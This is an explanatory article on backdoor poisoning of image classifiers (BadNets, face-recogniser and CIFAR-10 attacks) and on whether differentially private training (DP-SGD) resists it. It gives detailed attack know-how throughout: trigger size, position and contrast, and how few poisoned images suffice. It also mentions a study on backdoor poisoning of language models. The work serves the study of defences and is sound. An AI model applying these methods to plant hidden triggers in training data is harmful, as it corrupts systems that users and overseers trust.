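# Backdoor Poisoning of Image Classifiers and Whether Differentially Private Training Resists It

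## Backdoors, triggers and differentially private training: the basic ideas

In a backdoor poisoning attack, an attacker adds altered examples to a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves normally except on inputs that contain a particular pattern. The pattern is called the trigger, and the hidden behaviour it activates is the backdoor. For an image classifier, the trigger can be a small patch of bright pixels in one corner. The backdoor is usually a wrong label, so the model might classify a handwritten 7 with the patch as a 1.

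Differentially private training was developed to protect personal data. It limits how much any one training example can change the model, so that someone inspecting the model cannot tell with much confidence whether a given record was in the training set. A poisoned image is also a training example, so the same limit should reduce its effect. Du, Jia and Song (2019) made this argument in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection via Differential Privacy* and tested it on handwritten digits. Later experiments on small image collections have reached opposite conclusions. When the attack does fail, it is also unclear whether the cause is gradient clipping, noise or simply a less accurate model.

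### How an image classifier learns

An image classifier computes a score for each class from an image's pixel values and labels the image with the highest-scoring class. The classifier is a neural network, a chain of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training is the search for parameter values that give the right labels on images that people have already labelled.

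The standard search method is stochastic gradient descent, which starts the parameters at random values. At each step, the training program draws a small batch of images and computes a loss for each, a number that is high when the network gives a low score to the image's recorded label. From each loss it computes a gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. Geometrically, the gradient is an arrow with a direction and a length, in a space with one dimension per parameter. The program averages the batch's gradients, moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction, and draws the next batch. One pass through the training set is called an epoch, and training usually takes many epochs.

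The training procedure does not check whether labels are correct. A 7 labelled 1 pushes the parameters towards classifying such images as 1, just as a correctly labelled example pushes them towards its own label. The mislabelled example also tends to have a large gradient, because a network that already recognises sevens has a high loss on it, and a high loss generally goes with a large gradient.

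Three public collections of labelled images are the usual test beds. LeCun, Cortes and Burges (*The MNIST Database*) assembled MNIST from the digits 0 to 9 as handwritten by US Census Bureau employees and high-school students. Its classes are not quite equal in size, and *MNIST Dataset* lists 5,421 training images of the digit 5 and 6,742 of the digit 1. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) built *Fashion-MNIST*, a harder replacement in the same format, from the clothing retailer Zalando's product photographs. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky created with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles.

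| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image size | 28 × 28, greyscale | 28 × 28, greyscale | 32 × 32, colour |
| Numbers per image | 784 | 784 | 3,072 |
| Classes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Training images | 60,000 | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| Training images per class | 5,421 to 6,742 | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| Test images | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Fashion-MNIST is harder to classify than MNIST. When Xiao and colleagues ran the same set of fairly simple classifiers on both, the best accuracy was 97.8% on MNIST and 89.7% on Fashion-MNIST. MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 are all still very simple by the standards of deployed systems, but research on backdoor defences relies heavily on them. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers in the field and found that over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

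### Kinds of poisoning

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks by what an attacker who can add to a training set wants to achieve. Availability poisoning degrades the model's overall performance, which ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal. Targeted poisoning changes the prediction on a few images the attacker chose in advance, such as one photograph of one person. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker chooses a trigger, and anyone who knows it can then make the model misclassify many different images by adding the trigger to them.

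Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the first demonstration in *BadNets*. Their attacker was a dishonest contractor who runs the whole training process, but they planted the backdoor mainly by adding images, which an outsider with access to the data could also do. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022) write the training loss as the sum of one term for the clean images and one for the poisoned images. The attack works because a network with spare parameters can reduce both terms at once. It learns the ordinary features of a 7 from the clean images, and it learns the trigger as an extra feature that overrides them.

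In the standard attack, called dirty-label or corrupted-label poisoning, the poisoned image carries the trigger and a wrong label. In a clean-label attack, the image keeps its correct label. For example, the attacker puts the trigger on images that really are 1s, and the network may learn to use it as a sign of a 1. NIST notes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned images but are more realistic, since an attacker who can submit images often has no control over who labels them. Most of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed had been tested only against mislabelled images.

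The attacker also chooses how the network should classify triggered images. In the simplest design, it assigns every triggered image to a single target class, whatever the image shows. A narrower design targets only images from one true class, called the base class, so that triggered 7s, for example, are classified as 1s. Gu and colleagues also tried an all-to-all attack, in which a triggered digit *i* is classified as *i* + 1. This is harder to learn, because the network has to recognise both the trigger and the digit and combine the two.

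The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned images as a share of the whole training set. Some papers instead report the share of one class, which is about ten times larger when there are ten classes. For example, adding 600 triggered images labelled "bag" to Fashion-MNIST gives a poisoning rate of about 1%, but those images make up 9% of everything labelled "bag".

### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

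The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the network assigns to the attacker's chosen label. Guo and colleagues exclude images that already belong to the target class because, if the target is 1, classifying a triggered 1 as a 1 is not evidence that the attack worked. Clean accuracy is the share of test images without the trigger that the network labels correctly.

Neither clean accuracy nor attack success rate means much alone. A network that labels every image as a 1 has an attack success rate of 100%, but its clean accuracy is about 10% and nobody would call it backdoored. A network that guesses at random has an attack success rate of about 10%, so reporting only that figure could make a useless classifier look like a successful defence. Clean accuracy alone can also mislead. Gu and colleagues point out that a buyer who validates a network on ordinary images will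 never show it the trigger, so a backdoored network can pass with a normal score.

Private training lowers a network's accuracy, which moves it some way towards the random guesser. A fall in attack success under private training therefore has at least two possible explanations. The procedure may have suppressed the poisoned images in particular, or the network may have learnt less of everything.

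### What differential privacy guarantees

Let *M* be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let *D* and *D′* be two training sets that differ in one example. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outcomes,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

Changing one training example can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means a stronger guarantee. Researchers commonly set δ to 0.00001 on these datasets.

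The outcome can be anything, including a success for the attacker. Suppose training on clean data has a 1% chance of producing a network that labels a certain triggered 7 as a 1. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, so after the attacker adds one poisoned image, that probability is at most 2.7% (plus δ). At ε = 8 the factor is nearly 3,000 and the bound exceeds 100%, so it rules out nothing. Papers use budgets of both sizes and call the training differentially private in either case.

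Papers define "differ in one example" in different ways. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) compares a dataset with the same dataset minus one image and its label. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) allows one example to be replaced by another. An attacker who alters an existing image replaces one example, which counts as two changes under the first definition, a removal and an addition. The same value of ε can therefore give somewhat different guarantees under the two definitions.

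The guarantee also covers only part of what a defender wants. A backdoor attacker alters both the training set and, later, the image that the network has to classify. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) therefore defines robustness to backdoors as the prediction staying the same under both changes. Private training limits only the effect of the first. It restricts how much a poisoned training image can change the network's output on any given picture, but a trigger large enough to confuse a network trained on clean data would still confuse a private one. This gap is probably small for a patch of a few pixels.

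### One step of DP-SGD

The most prominent way to obtain the guarantee for a neural network is DP-SGD, which is gradient descent with two additions. Its guarantee covers the image and label together, while label differential privacy covers only the label. An alternative to DP-SGD is PATE, in which many teacher models vote on the labels for a student model. In Abadi and colleagues' version of DP-SGD, one step runs as follows.

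1. Draw a random batch, which each training image enters with probability *q*, the sampling rate.
2. Compute the gradient *g* of the loss separately for each image in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to the clipping norm *C*: if the length of *g* exceeds *C*, shrink *g* to length *C* and keep its direction; otherwise leave it alone.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add to every coordinate of the sum a random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ*C*, where σ is the noise multiplier.
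5. Divide by the expected batch size, multiply by the learning rate, and subtract the result from the parameters.

Ordinary training sometimes clips gradients too, to keep training stable, but clipping the average gradient of the batch is usually enough for that. DP-SGD has to clip each image's gradient separately, because clipping the average doesn't limit how much of it can come from a single image.

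Suppose a batch contains nine clean images and one poisoned image. Each clean image's gradient has length 1 and, for simplicity, points east. The poisoned image's gradient has length 20 and points north. Without clipping, the gradients sum to 9 east and 20 north, so the single poisoned image turns the step 66 degrees away from the direction of the clean gradients.

Clipping at *C* = 1 leaves the nine clean gradients unchanged and shrinks the poisoned gradient from 20 to 1. The sum is then 9 east and 1 north, only about 6 degrees off due east. With σ = 1, the noise added in each direction is typically about 1 in size, which is as large as the poisoned image's northward push but much smaller than the clean images' eastward push of 9.

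Setting *C* too high or too low can cause problems. At *C* = 20 nothing gets clipped, and the noise, which scales with *C*, has a typical size of 20 and swamps the clean images as well. At *C* = 0.1 all ten gradients shrink to 0.1, and the sum points the same way as at *C* = 1 only because the clean gradients in this example are identical. Real gradients vary in length and direction, and Abadi and colleagues warn that a very low clipping norm can make the average point far away from the true gradient. They suggest setting *C* to the median length of the unclipped gradients, which is 1 in this example.

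Clipping shortens a poisoned image's gradient without changing its direction. Jagielski and colleagues observe that many poisoning attacks depend on large gradients and therefore do much worse under clipping. Clipping does not affect a poisoned image whose gradient is already shorter than *C*.

### Where ε comes from, and what it costs

Every step of DP-SGD uses the training data and uses up some of the privacy budget. The total, ε, depends on the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate *q* and the number of steps *T*. Abadi and colleagues proved that, within a certain range and for a fixed δ, DP-SGD satisfies a privacy guarantee with ε proportional to *q*√*T*/σ. This ε falls with more noise and rises with larger batches or longer training. The clipping norm *C* does not appear in the expression because the noise already scales with it.

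With *q* = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, they calculated ε = 1.26 after 100 epochs, or 10,000 steps, and 2.55 after 400 epochs. Quadrupling the steps about doubled ε, as expected if ε grows with the square root of the number of steps. The best general method available before theirs gave 9.34 and 24.22 for the same two runs. The choice of method for calculating ε changes neither the trained networks nor their resistance to poisoning. A published ε is a proven upper bound, and two experiments with the same ε may have used quite different amounts of noise.

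Without noise (σ = 0), no finite ε is possible. For a given starting point and sequence of batches, the data completely determine the trained parameters, so swapping one example can produce parameters that previously had probability zero, and multiplying zero by e^ε still gives zero. Clipping alone therefore gives no privacy guarantee, as Jagielski and colleagues stress, though it may well weaken an attack in practice.

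The noise lowers accuracy on clean images. On MNIST, Abadi and colleagues reached 98.3% without privacy, 97% at ε = 8, 95% at ε = 2 and 90% at ε = 0.5. Methods have improved since. *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026) collects results for plain DP-SGD that range from 96.4% to 98.6% on MNIST and from 84.1% to 89.8% on Fashion-MNIST. The loss is still much larger on CIFAR-10. The best DP-SGD results cited in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) for networks trained from scratch are 56.4% at ε = 1 and 81.4% at ε = 8, while ordinary networks had already passed 96% by 2016.

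### Limited influence, and images that agree

The case for DP-SGD as a defence follows from the clipping example. Du and colleagues treat poisoned images as outliers, rare examples that do not fit the rest of the data. A network trained without differential privacy has enough parameters to memorise them. Under DP-SGD, each outlier can contribute at most *C* to any step, and the noise masks a contribution of that size. The resulting network should therefore be close to one trained without the outlier.

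However, a backdoor normally relies on many poisoned images rather than one outlier. These images share a trigger and usually a label, so their gradients point in similar directions. If three of the ten images in the batch are poisoned instead of one, the clipped gradients sum to 7 east and 3 north, which is 23 degrees away from the direction of the clean gradients. Differential privacy also covers several changed examples through a weaker guarantee called group privacy, but this guarantee weakens quickly as the number of changed examples grows. In the bound that Du and colleagues derive, the number of outliers is multiplied by ε inside an exponential, and they conclude that more outliers call for a smaller ε.

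A rough calculation for the run above with ε = 1.26 on MNIST shows how the number of poisoned images matters. The sampling rate of 0.01 gives batches of about 600 images, and one poisoned image appears in about 100 of the 10,000 batches. If its clipped gradient always had the full length *C* and pointed the same way, it would contribute 100*C* in total. The noise along that direction is 4*C* per step, but it partly cancels out and comes to about 400*C* over 10,000 steps, which is enough to hide the single image. At a poisoning rate of 1%, there are 600 such images, and together they could contribute 60,000*C* against the same 400*C* of noise.

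That figure is an upper bound, because the gradients of poisoned images never agree perfectly and they shrink once the network has learned the trigger. The clean images may do little to counteract these gradients, even though they are numerous. Gu and colleagues checked that the bottom right corner of every clean MNIST image is dark, which means a pixel value of zero in the raw data. In a simple fully connected network that takes those raw values as input, a pixel at zero contributes nothing to the gradient of the weights attached to it, so only the poisoned images and the noise change those weights.

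## BadNets: a few pixels in the corner of a handwritten digit

Gu and colleagues tried two triggers on MNIST images, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels. They put both in the bottom right corner, which is always dark, so that no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor by accident.

In Gu and colleagues' scenario, the victim specifies the network's design and a dishonest contractor trains it. She accepts the trained parameters if the network scores well enough on her private test images. Besides adding training images, the contractor can change the learning rate or batch size, or write the parameters by hand. He can't change the design. If he could, he would build one network to read digits, a second to look for the trigger and a third to choose between their answers. Gu and colleagues wanted to know whether an ordinary digit classifier could do all three tasks.

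### Ninety attacks with a single pixel

The classifier in BadNets was a small convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image and records how well each spot matches each filter. Its first layer had 16 filters of 5 × 5 pixels, and its second had 32 filters. Two fully connected layers then turned the matches into ten scores, one for each digit. The network had about 281,000 parameters. When trained without poisoned images, it classified 99.5% of clean digits correctly.

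BadNets poisoned the training set by copying randomly chosen images, adding the trigger to the copies, relabelling them and putting them in alongside the originals. In the single-target attack, a triggered digit *i* gets the label *j*. BadNets tested all 90 pairs of *i* and *j* with the one-pixel trigger. The attack success rate was lowest for 1s labelled as 5s, at 99.91%. Clean error was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data, and was sometimes slightly below it.

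The all-to-all attack, which shifts every triggered digit to the next label, succeeded on 99.44% of triggered digits. The backdoored network misread 0.48% of clean digits, against 0.50% for the network trained without poisoned data. The attack failed mostly on digits that the network also misread more often without the trigger. It failed on 0.99% of triggered 9s, and the network misread 0.99% of clean 9s, while for 1s the two figures were 0.18% and 0.26%. This fits a network that recognises the digit and then shifts the label, because misreading the digit also makes the shifted label wrong.

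These scores are close to perfect, but the conditions favored the attacker. The smallest share of triggered images that Gu and colleagues mention is 10%, which is a lot for an outsider to add to someone else's dataset unnoticed. In some of the attacks, training did not converge until they changed the step size or the batch size, which an outsider couldn't do. They also did not try any training method designed to resist poisoning, so the experiment doesn't show how clipping or noise would have affected the attacks.

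### Why the network learns the rule

In the attack that turns 7s into 1s, the poisoned images are copies, so the training set contains some 7s twice, once with the label 7 and once with a bright pixel and the label 1. The pixel is the only difference between the two images, so a network can't have a low loss on both unless its scores depend on that pixel. Even a network that memorised each poisoned image separately would need the pixel to tell that image from the original.

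Memorising the poisoned images is also harder than learning the pixel, because the handwriting varies from one poisoned 7 to the next while the pixel stays the same. Training steps on different poisoned images therefore keep strengthening the response to the pixel. Any change that makes the network more likely to classify 7s in general as 1s raises the loss on the clean 7s, and the next batches undo it.

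A classifier needs very little capacity to detect the pixel. Suppose a simple classifier scores each digit by adding up weighted pixels, and a typical 7 scores 8 points higher as a 7 than as a 1. A weight of 10 from the corner pixel to the score for 1 reverses that order whenever the pixel has its full value of 1. On a clean image the pixel is 0, so the weight adds nothing and clean accuracy doesn't change.

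Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, found much the same thing in a real classifier. They trained a linear model to separate 7s from 1s after poisoning 10% of the training data with a 3 × 3 patch in the corner. Poisoning increased the model's weights, which were high exactly where the patch was. Linear models had to increase their weights to learn the backdoor, so a strong penalty on large weights slowed that learning. At some penalty settings, classifiers kept high accuracy on clean data but largely failed to learn the trigger. This matters for judging DP-SGD because it shows that some resistance to backdoors is available without per-example clipping or noise.

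One extra weight can't implement every backdoor. If the pixel raises the score for 1 enough to turn 7s into 1s, the same pixel can't also turn 1s into 7s. Cinà and colleagues therefore had to give each base class its own trigger. The all-to-all attack uses one trigger for ten different shifts, which the small MNIST network evidently had the capacity to learn.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, worked out the mathematics of a simple case. They consider two classes of data with Gaussian noise. The attacker adds a pattern of strength α to a fraction π of one class and gives those examples the other class's label. The classifier is a single artificial neuron,

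*f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + (β/2)(*u*·*x*)² + *c*,

which decides the class by the sign of *f*. The first term is an ordinary linear score. The second responds to the size of one feature, *u*·*x*, and β sets how strongly.

Training on clean data gives β = 0, so the squared term has no effect. With poisoned data, if *u* lines up with the trigger, β grows in proportion to πα². A triggered input has a feature value of about α, so the squared term moves it towards the target class by an amount proportional to πα² × α² = πα⁴. In a purely linear classifier, the shift is only about πα², because poisoning tilts the weights by about πα and the trigger multiplies that by α.

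An attacker with one-hundredth as many poisoned examples needs a trigger ten times as strong to have the same effect on the linear classifier, but only about 3.2 times as strong for the classifier with the squared term. Clean accuracy hardly changes for either classifier because the poison's leading effects on the two classes cancel out. On data modelled on MNIST's 3s and 8s, with 1% of one class poisoned (0.5% of the training set), the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the squared term and 15% of the time without it.

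Seddik and Seddik's trigger is a pattern across the whole image, chosen to lie along the direction in which the images already vary most, unlike a bright pixel in a dark corner. Their main results also assume that the neuron already has the ideal *u*. When they trained *u* as well, its overlap with the trigger reached between 0.6 and 0.95 of the maximum, so the assumption is only moderately optimistic. In larger networks, too, they could use a weaker trigger when they trained the network's features than when they froze them.

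### Finding the trigger inside the network

Gu and colleagues plotted the first-layer filters of their all-to-all MNIST networks and found some that appeared to be dedicated to the trigger, for both the single pixel and the pattern. This is a judgement by eye, but it fits the argument above that a few small filters are enough.

BadNets then tested the attack on photographs of US traffic signs, using a larger network that first locates a sign and then classifies it as a stop sign, speed-limit sign or warning sign. The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, and the attack relabelled stop signs as speed-limit signs.

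| Sticker | Clean accuracy | Triggered stop signs classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

They also stuck a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network classified the stop sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

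In another version, every sign with a yellow square got a random wrong label, and the backdoored network's accuracy on triggered signs fell to 1.3%. The accuracy of a network trained on clean data also fell on those signs, from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because the square hides part of the sign. Private training can't prevent that kind of damage, but it doesn't arise with the single-pixel MNIST trigger, which sits in an empty corner of the image and doesn't cover the digit.

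The traffic-sign networks had no obvious trigger filters in the first layer. Gu and colleagues suggest that the stickers appear at too many sizes and angles for one small filter, so the network detects them over several layers. They did find three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active on triggered images and inactive on clean ones. These measurements are averages over many images, so they don't prove that the neurons cause the wrong answer.

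In a further experiment, a second victim downloaded the backdoored US network, kept its convolutional layers, and retrained the rest on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The resulting network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, but only 61.6% of triggered ones. When Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights feeding the three groups of neurons by 20, accuracy fell to 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on triggered signs. The much larger fall on triggered signs is stronger evidence that these neurons carry the trigger, though the loss on clean signs shows that amplifying them also harms ordinary classification.

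The backdoor survived this retraining at least partly because the convolutional layers stayed fixed. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) reports that training for a few more epochs on a small set of clean images can make a backdoor ineffective without hurting the model's performance.

The best causal evidence comes from vision transformers, a newer type of network that cuts an image into squares and passes information between them. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) ran the same images through backdoored transformers with and without the trigger, and averaged the difference in the internal values to get a single direction for each model. They then changed the weights so that the model could no longer add anything to its internal values along that direction. Across 33 backdoored models,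 the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy went from 82.8% to 82.0%. On CIFAR-10 alone, attack success fell to 0.3%. The method requires knowing the trigger, so it is useful for studying backdoors but not as a practical defence. The results show that a backdoor in a large network can be almost entirely separate from the network's ordinary work, much like the corner weight in the linear classifier.

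### Size, position and visibility

Gu and colleagues planted a backdoor with a single-pixel trigger, but they retrained the whole network on heavily poisoned data. Abad and colleagues tested triggers under tougher conditions in a 2023 study separate from the review of 183 papers. They trained more than 11,000 backdoored models, starting from networks pretrained on other images and keeping most layers frozen. They poisoned between 0.5% and 2% of the training data. Their triggers were square patches with sides of 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width. A single MNIST pixel is 3.6% of the image's width, slightly less than the smallest patch.

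On MNIST, attacks on AlexNet, an older and fairly simple network, succeeded only about 10% of the time with the two smaller patches, but as much as 80% with the largest. In one test of a deeper network at a poisoning rate of 1%, widening the patch from 6% to 8% raised the success rate from 40% to over 90%. With large patches, the poisoning rate hardly mattered. Abad and colleagues conclude that trigger size matters more than the poisoning rate. That seems a fair comparison for the ranges they tried, because the largest patch has four times the area of the smallest, and the highest poisoning rate is also four times the lowest. They also found that backdoors are easier to plant when the network trains from scratch, as Seddik and Seddik's analysis would predict, so their success rates probably understate the risk for a network with no frozen layers.

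Bigger patches stop helping at some point. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) tested square patches from 1 to 96 pixels wide on a driving program that learns from images, with 5% of the data poisoned. The attack was almost perfectly reliable with a patch 5 or 10 pixels wide, and larger ones added nothing. Too big a patch can even weaken the attack. In *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026), which attacks a system that sorts unlabelled images into groups, a 50-pixel trigger cut accuracy from 89.0% to 73.3%, but a 60-pixel trigger cut it only to 79.4%. The suggested reason is that an oversized patch interferes with the picture itself and stops working as a compact shortcut, but the evidence is thin because it comes from three sizes on one dataset.

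The best position for the trigger depends on the images. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Abad and colleagues found that small patches worked better in a corner than in the middle, where they overlap the digit or object. With the largest patch, position made no noticeable difference. On TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes, patches in the middle worked and patches in the corners mostly failed. Abad and colleagues think this is because the subjects of the photographs are often off-centre. In *BadBone* (2026), which plants backdoors in pretrained networks that users later adapt to new tasks, position hardly mattered. A trigger in the centre raised the misclassification rate by 42.0 points, and one in the bottom right corner by 41.5.

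Contrast with the background matters because the trigger has to be something that clean images lack. Abad and colleagues found that white patches worked well in the corners of MNIST images, whereas black ones mostly failed. A black patch on a black background doesn't change the image, so a poisoned 7 is the same as a clean 7 with the wrong label.

Attackers use fainter triggers to escape human inspection, but these are harder to plant. Abad and colleagues tested two methods that spread a barely visible change over the whole image. SSBA hides a slightly different faint pattern in each picture, and WaNet bends the picture a little. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the best attack success rate was 90% for SSBA and 59% for WaNet, compared with 99% for an ordinary patch. At 0.5%, SSBA reached at most 50% and WaNet at most 12%, the latter being about the rate expected from random guessing among ten classes.

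## How many poisoned images a backdoor needs

An attacker may need very few poisoned images when training has no defence. On CIFAR-10, three images brought the attack success rate of a deliberately easy trigger about halfway to its maximum. For a face recogniser trained on about 600,000 photographs, 57 poisoned images were enough when the trigger was a pair of sunglasses. Fainter or more complicated triggers have needed hundreds or thousands. A defence that works against 50 poisoned images or a faint trigger may therefore fail against 500 images or a bolder trigger.

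BadNets is little help in finding the minimum number of poisoned images, because its smallest share of triggered images was already enough for the attack to work. Abad and colleagues list the shares as 10%, 30% and 50%, and on MNIST 10% means at least 6,000 digits. As Gu and colleagues raised the share, the attack failed less often on triggered digits, but the network misread more clean ones.

### A face recogniser and 57 photographs

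*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considers a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the network nor the clean training data and can add only a few images. The victim trains a nine-layer convolutional network to recognise 1,283 people in frames from YouTube videos. The attacker pastes a pair of purple sunglasses onto photographs of various people and labels every photograph as the same target person.

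With 57 such photographs, the network identified around 90% of the faces wearing the sunglasses as the target person. Chen and colleagues counted an identification only if the network gave it a probability above 85%, which is stricter than usual. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.5% and 98.0%, compared with 97.8% for a network trained without poisoned photographs.

Those 57 photographs are only about 0.01% of the collection, but the attack was easier than that percentage suggests. To balance the classes, Chen and colleagues drew 90 photographs of each person in every epoch, or 115,470 in total, so the poisoned ones could make up as much as 0.05% of an epoch. They were also a large part of their own class, about 11% if it had the average of about 470 photographs before the 57 were added.

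Chen and colleagues also reached a 100% success rate with only five poisoned photographs, but the trigger in that attack was one particular photograph of a face. The network had to recognise only that photograph with small random changes to its pixels, which is much easier than recognising sunglasses on anybody.

Chen and colleagues' results for a faint random pattern spread over the whole photograph show more clearly how success grows. The pattern made up 10% of each pixel's value in the poisoned photographs. They then tested the same networks with the pattern at three strengths.

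| Poisoned photographs | Share of all photographs | Success, pattern at 10% | Success, pattern at 20% | Success, pattern at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 0.02% | 3.4% | 38.5% | 68.9% |
| 230 | 0.04% | 8.7% | 53.8% | 96.7% |
| 577 | 0.1% | 28.0% | 85.9% | 99.9% |
| 1,154 | 0.2% | 44.9% | 95.6% | 100% |

With 115 poisoned photographs, the network learned part of the backdoor. The attack had a low success rate when the trigger pattern was as strong as in training, but a stronger pattern activated the backdoor. An attacker who can't add more images may still be able to use a stronger trigger later, so a low success rate at one trigger strength is weak evidence that a defence has stopped the network from learning the backdoor.

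### Measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, looked for the smallest number of poisoned images that could matter. They trained networks at many poisoning rates to find the point where the rise in attack success starts to slow. For simplicity, they also used the midpoint between the lowest and highest success rates. Their trigger was a patch covering 5% of the image, about 51 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture. They made it this large to get a lower bound for realistic triggers. They call real attacks with such large patches pointless, because a carefully designed patch of that size can fool an unpoisoned network.

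*Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) reports several CIFAR-10 results for a BadNets-style attack in which the attacker picks the images to poison. The table lists these alongside some results from Abad and colleagues, who used pretrained networks with most layers frozen.

| Dataset | Trigger and network | Poisoned images | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Source |
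|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | White patch, 4% or 6% of image width; AlexNet | 300 to 1,200 | 0.5% to 2% | about 10% | Abad and colleagues |
| MNIST | White patch, 8% of width; AlexNet | 300 to 1,200 | 0.5% to 2% | up to 80% | Abad and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Patch covering 5% of the area | 3 | 0.006% | about halfway to maximum | Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov |
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets-style trigger on selected images; ResNet-18 | 50 | 0.1% | 91.8% | *Confidence-driven Sampling* |
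| CIFAR-10 | Same | 100 | 0.2% | 93.6% | *Confidence-driven Sampling* |
| CIFAR-10 | Same | 250 | 0.5% | 96.7% | *Confidence-driven Sampling* |
| CIFAR-10 | Same | 500 | 1% | 98.4% | *Confidence-driven Sampling* |
| CIFAR-10 | Black patch, 4% of width; GoogLeNet | 250 | 0.5% | about 10% | Abad and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | White patch, 4% of width; GoogLeNet | 250 | 0.5% | almost 90% | Abad and colleagues |

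The rows come from different networks and triggers, so they don't form a single curve. With 250 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the success rate ranges from about 10% to 97%. Whether 0.5% poisoning is enough therefore depends on the trigger and the network. In the series with selected images, using ten times as many poisoned images raised the success rate by less than seven percentage points, so the steep part of that curve must lie below 50 images.

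### Why success rises steeply and then levels off

The simple digit classifier from the discussion of BadNets helps explain the shape. A typical 7 scored 8 points higher as a 7 than as a 1, and the attack had to give the trigger enough weight to reverse that lead. Real 7s vary, so suppose nearly all of them have leads between 5 and 11 points.

If a few poisoned images give the trigger a weight of 4, hardly any triggered 7s change label, even though the trigger already has half the weight of 8 that turns about half of them into 1s. At a weight of 11, nearly all of them become 1s. If the weight grows steadily with the number of poisoned images, the attack success rate would therefore barely change at first, then rise steeply, then level off. The same reasoning explains the face results, where a stronger pattern at test time made up for a weakly learned one.

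The weight also stops growing steadily, because the gradients of poisoned images shrink once the network has learned the trigger.

### How often a poisoned image reaches a batch

The network can learn the trigger only in training steps whose batch contains a poisoned image. Suppose each batch has 200 images drawn from the 60,000 in MNIST, which gives 300 batches per epoch. If a fraction *p* of the images is poisoned, the probability that a batch contains no poisoned image is (1 − *p*)^200.

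| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | Average per batch | Batches with at least one | Such batches per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60 | 0.2 | 18% | 54 |
| 0.5% | 300 | 1 | 63% | 190 |
| 1% | 600 | 2 | 87% | 260 |

Even if only 0.1% of the training images are poisoned, ten epochs include about 540 steps that push the network towards learning the trigger. In each of those steps, usually one of the 200 images is poisoned. If all gradients had the same length, the poisoned image's gradient would make up 0.5% of their combined length. If it were 20 times as long as the others, as in the earlier clipping example, it would make up about 9%.

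Going from 60 to 600 poisoned images multiplies the number of affected batches by only about five, because more of the poisoned images share a batch. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found some evidence that this sharing matters. They trained a language model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and put the trigger in 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples in each poisoned batch. When the percentage was higher, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. But they saw the effect only with many poisoned examples per batch, so it is probably small with two poisoned images in a batch of 200.

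### What makes a backdoor easier or harder to plant

The choice of trigger can change the number of poisoned images needed by a factor of ten. When Chen and colleagues added the sunglasses to photographs at only 20% strength, 57 poisoned photographs still gave a success rate above 90%. At the same strength, a large pair of black-framed reading glasses reached 7.25% with 57 photographs, and a medium pair reached 22% with 115. With 577, every pair of glasses they tried passed 90%. The researchers suggest that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they cover more of the face.

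A backdoor with shifted labels also needs more poisoned images than one with a single target label. Suppose an attacker poisons 600 MNIST digits. With one target label, all 600 train the network to give the same response. If each triggered digit must be labeled as the next one, only about 60 images train each change, such as 7 to 8. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also found that more complex backdoors needed higher poisoning rates on CIFAR-10.

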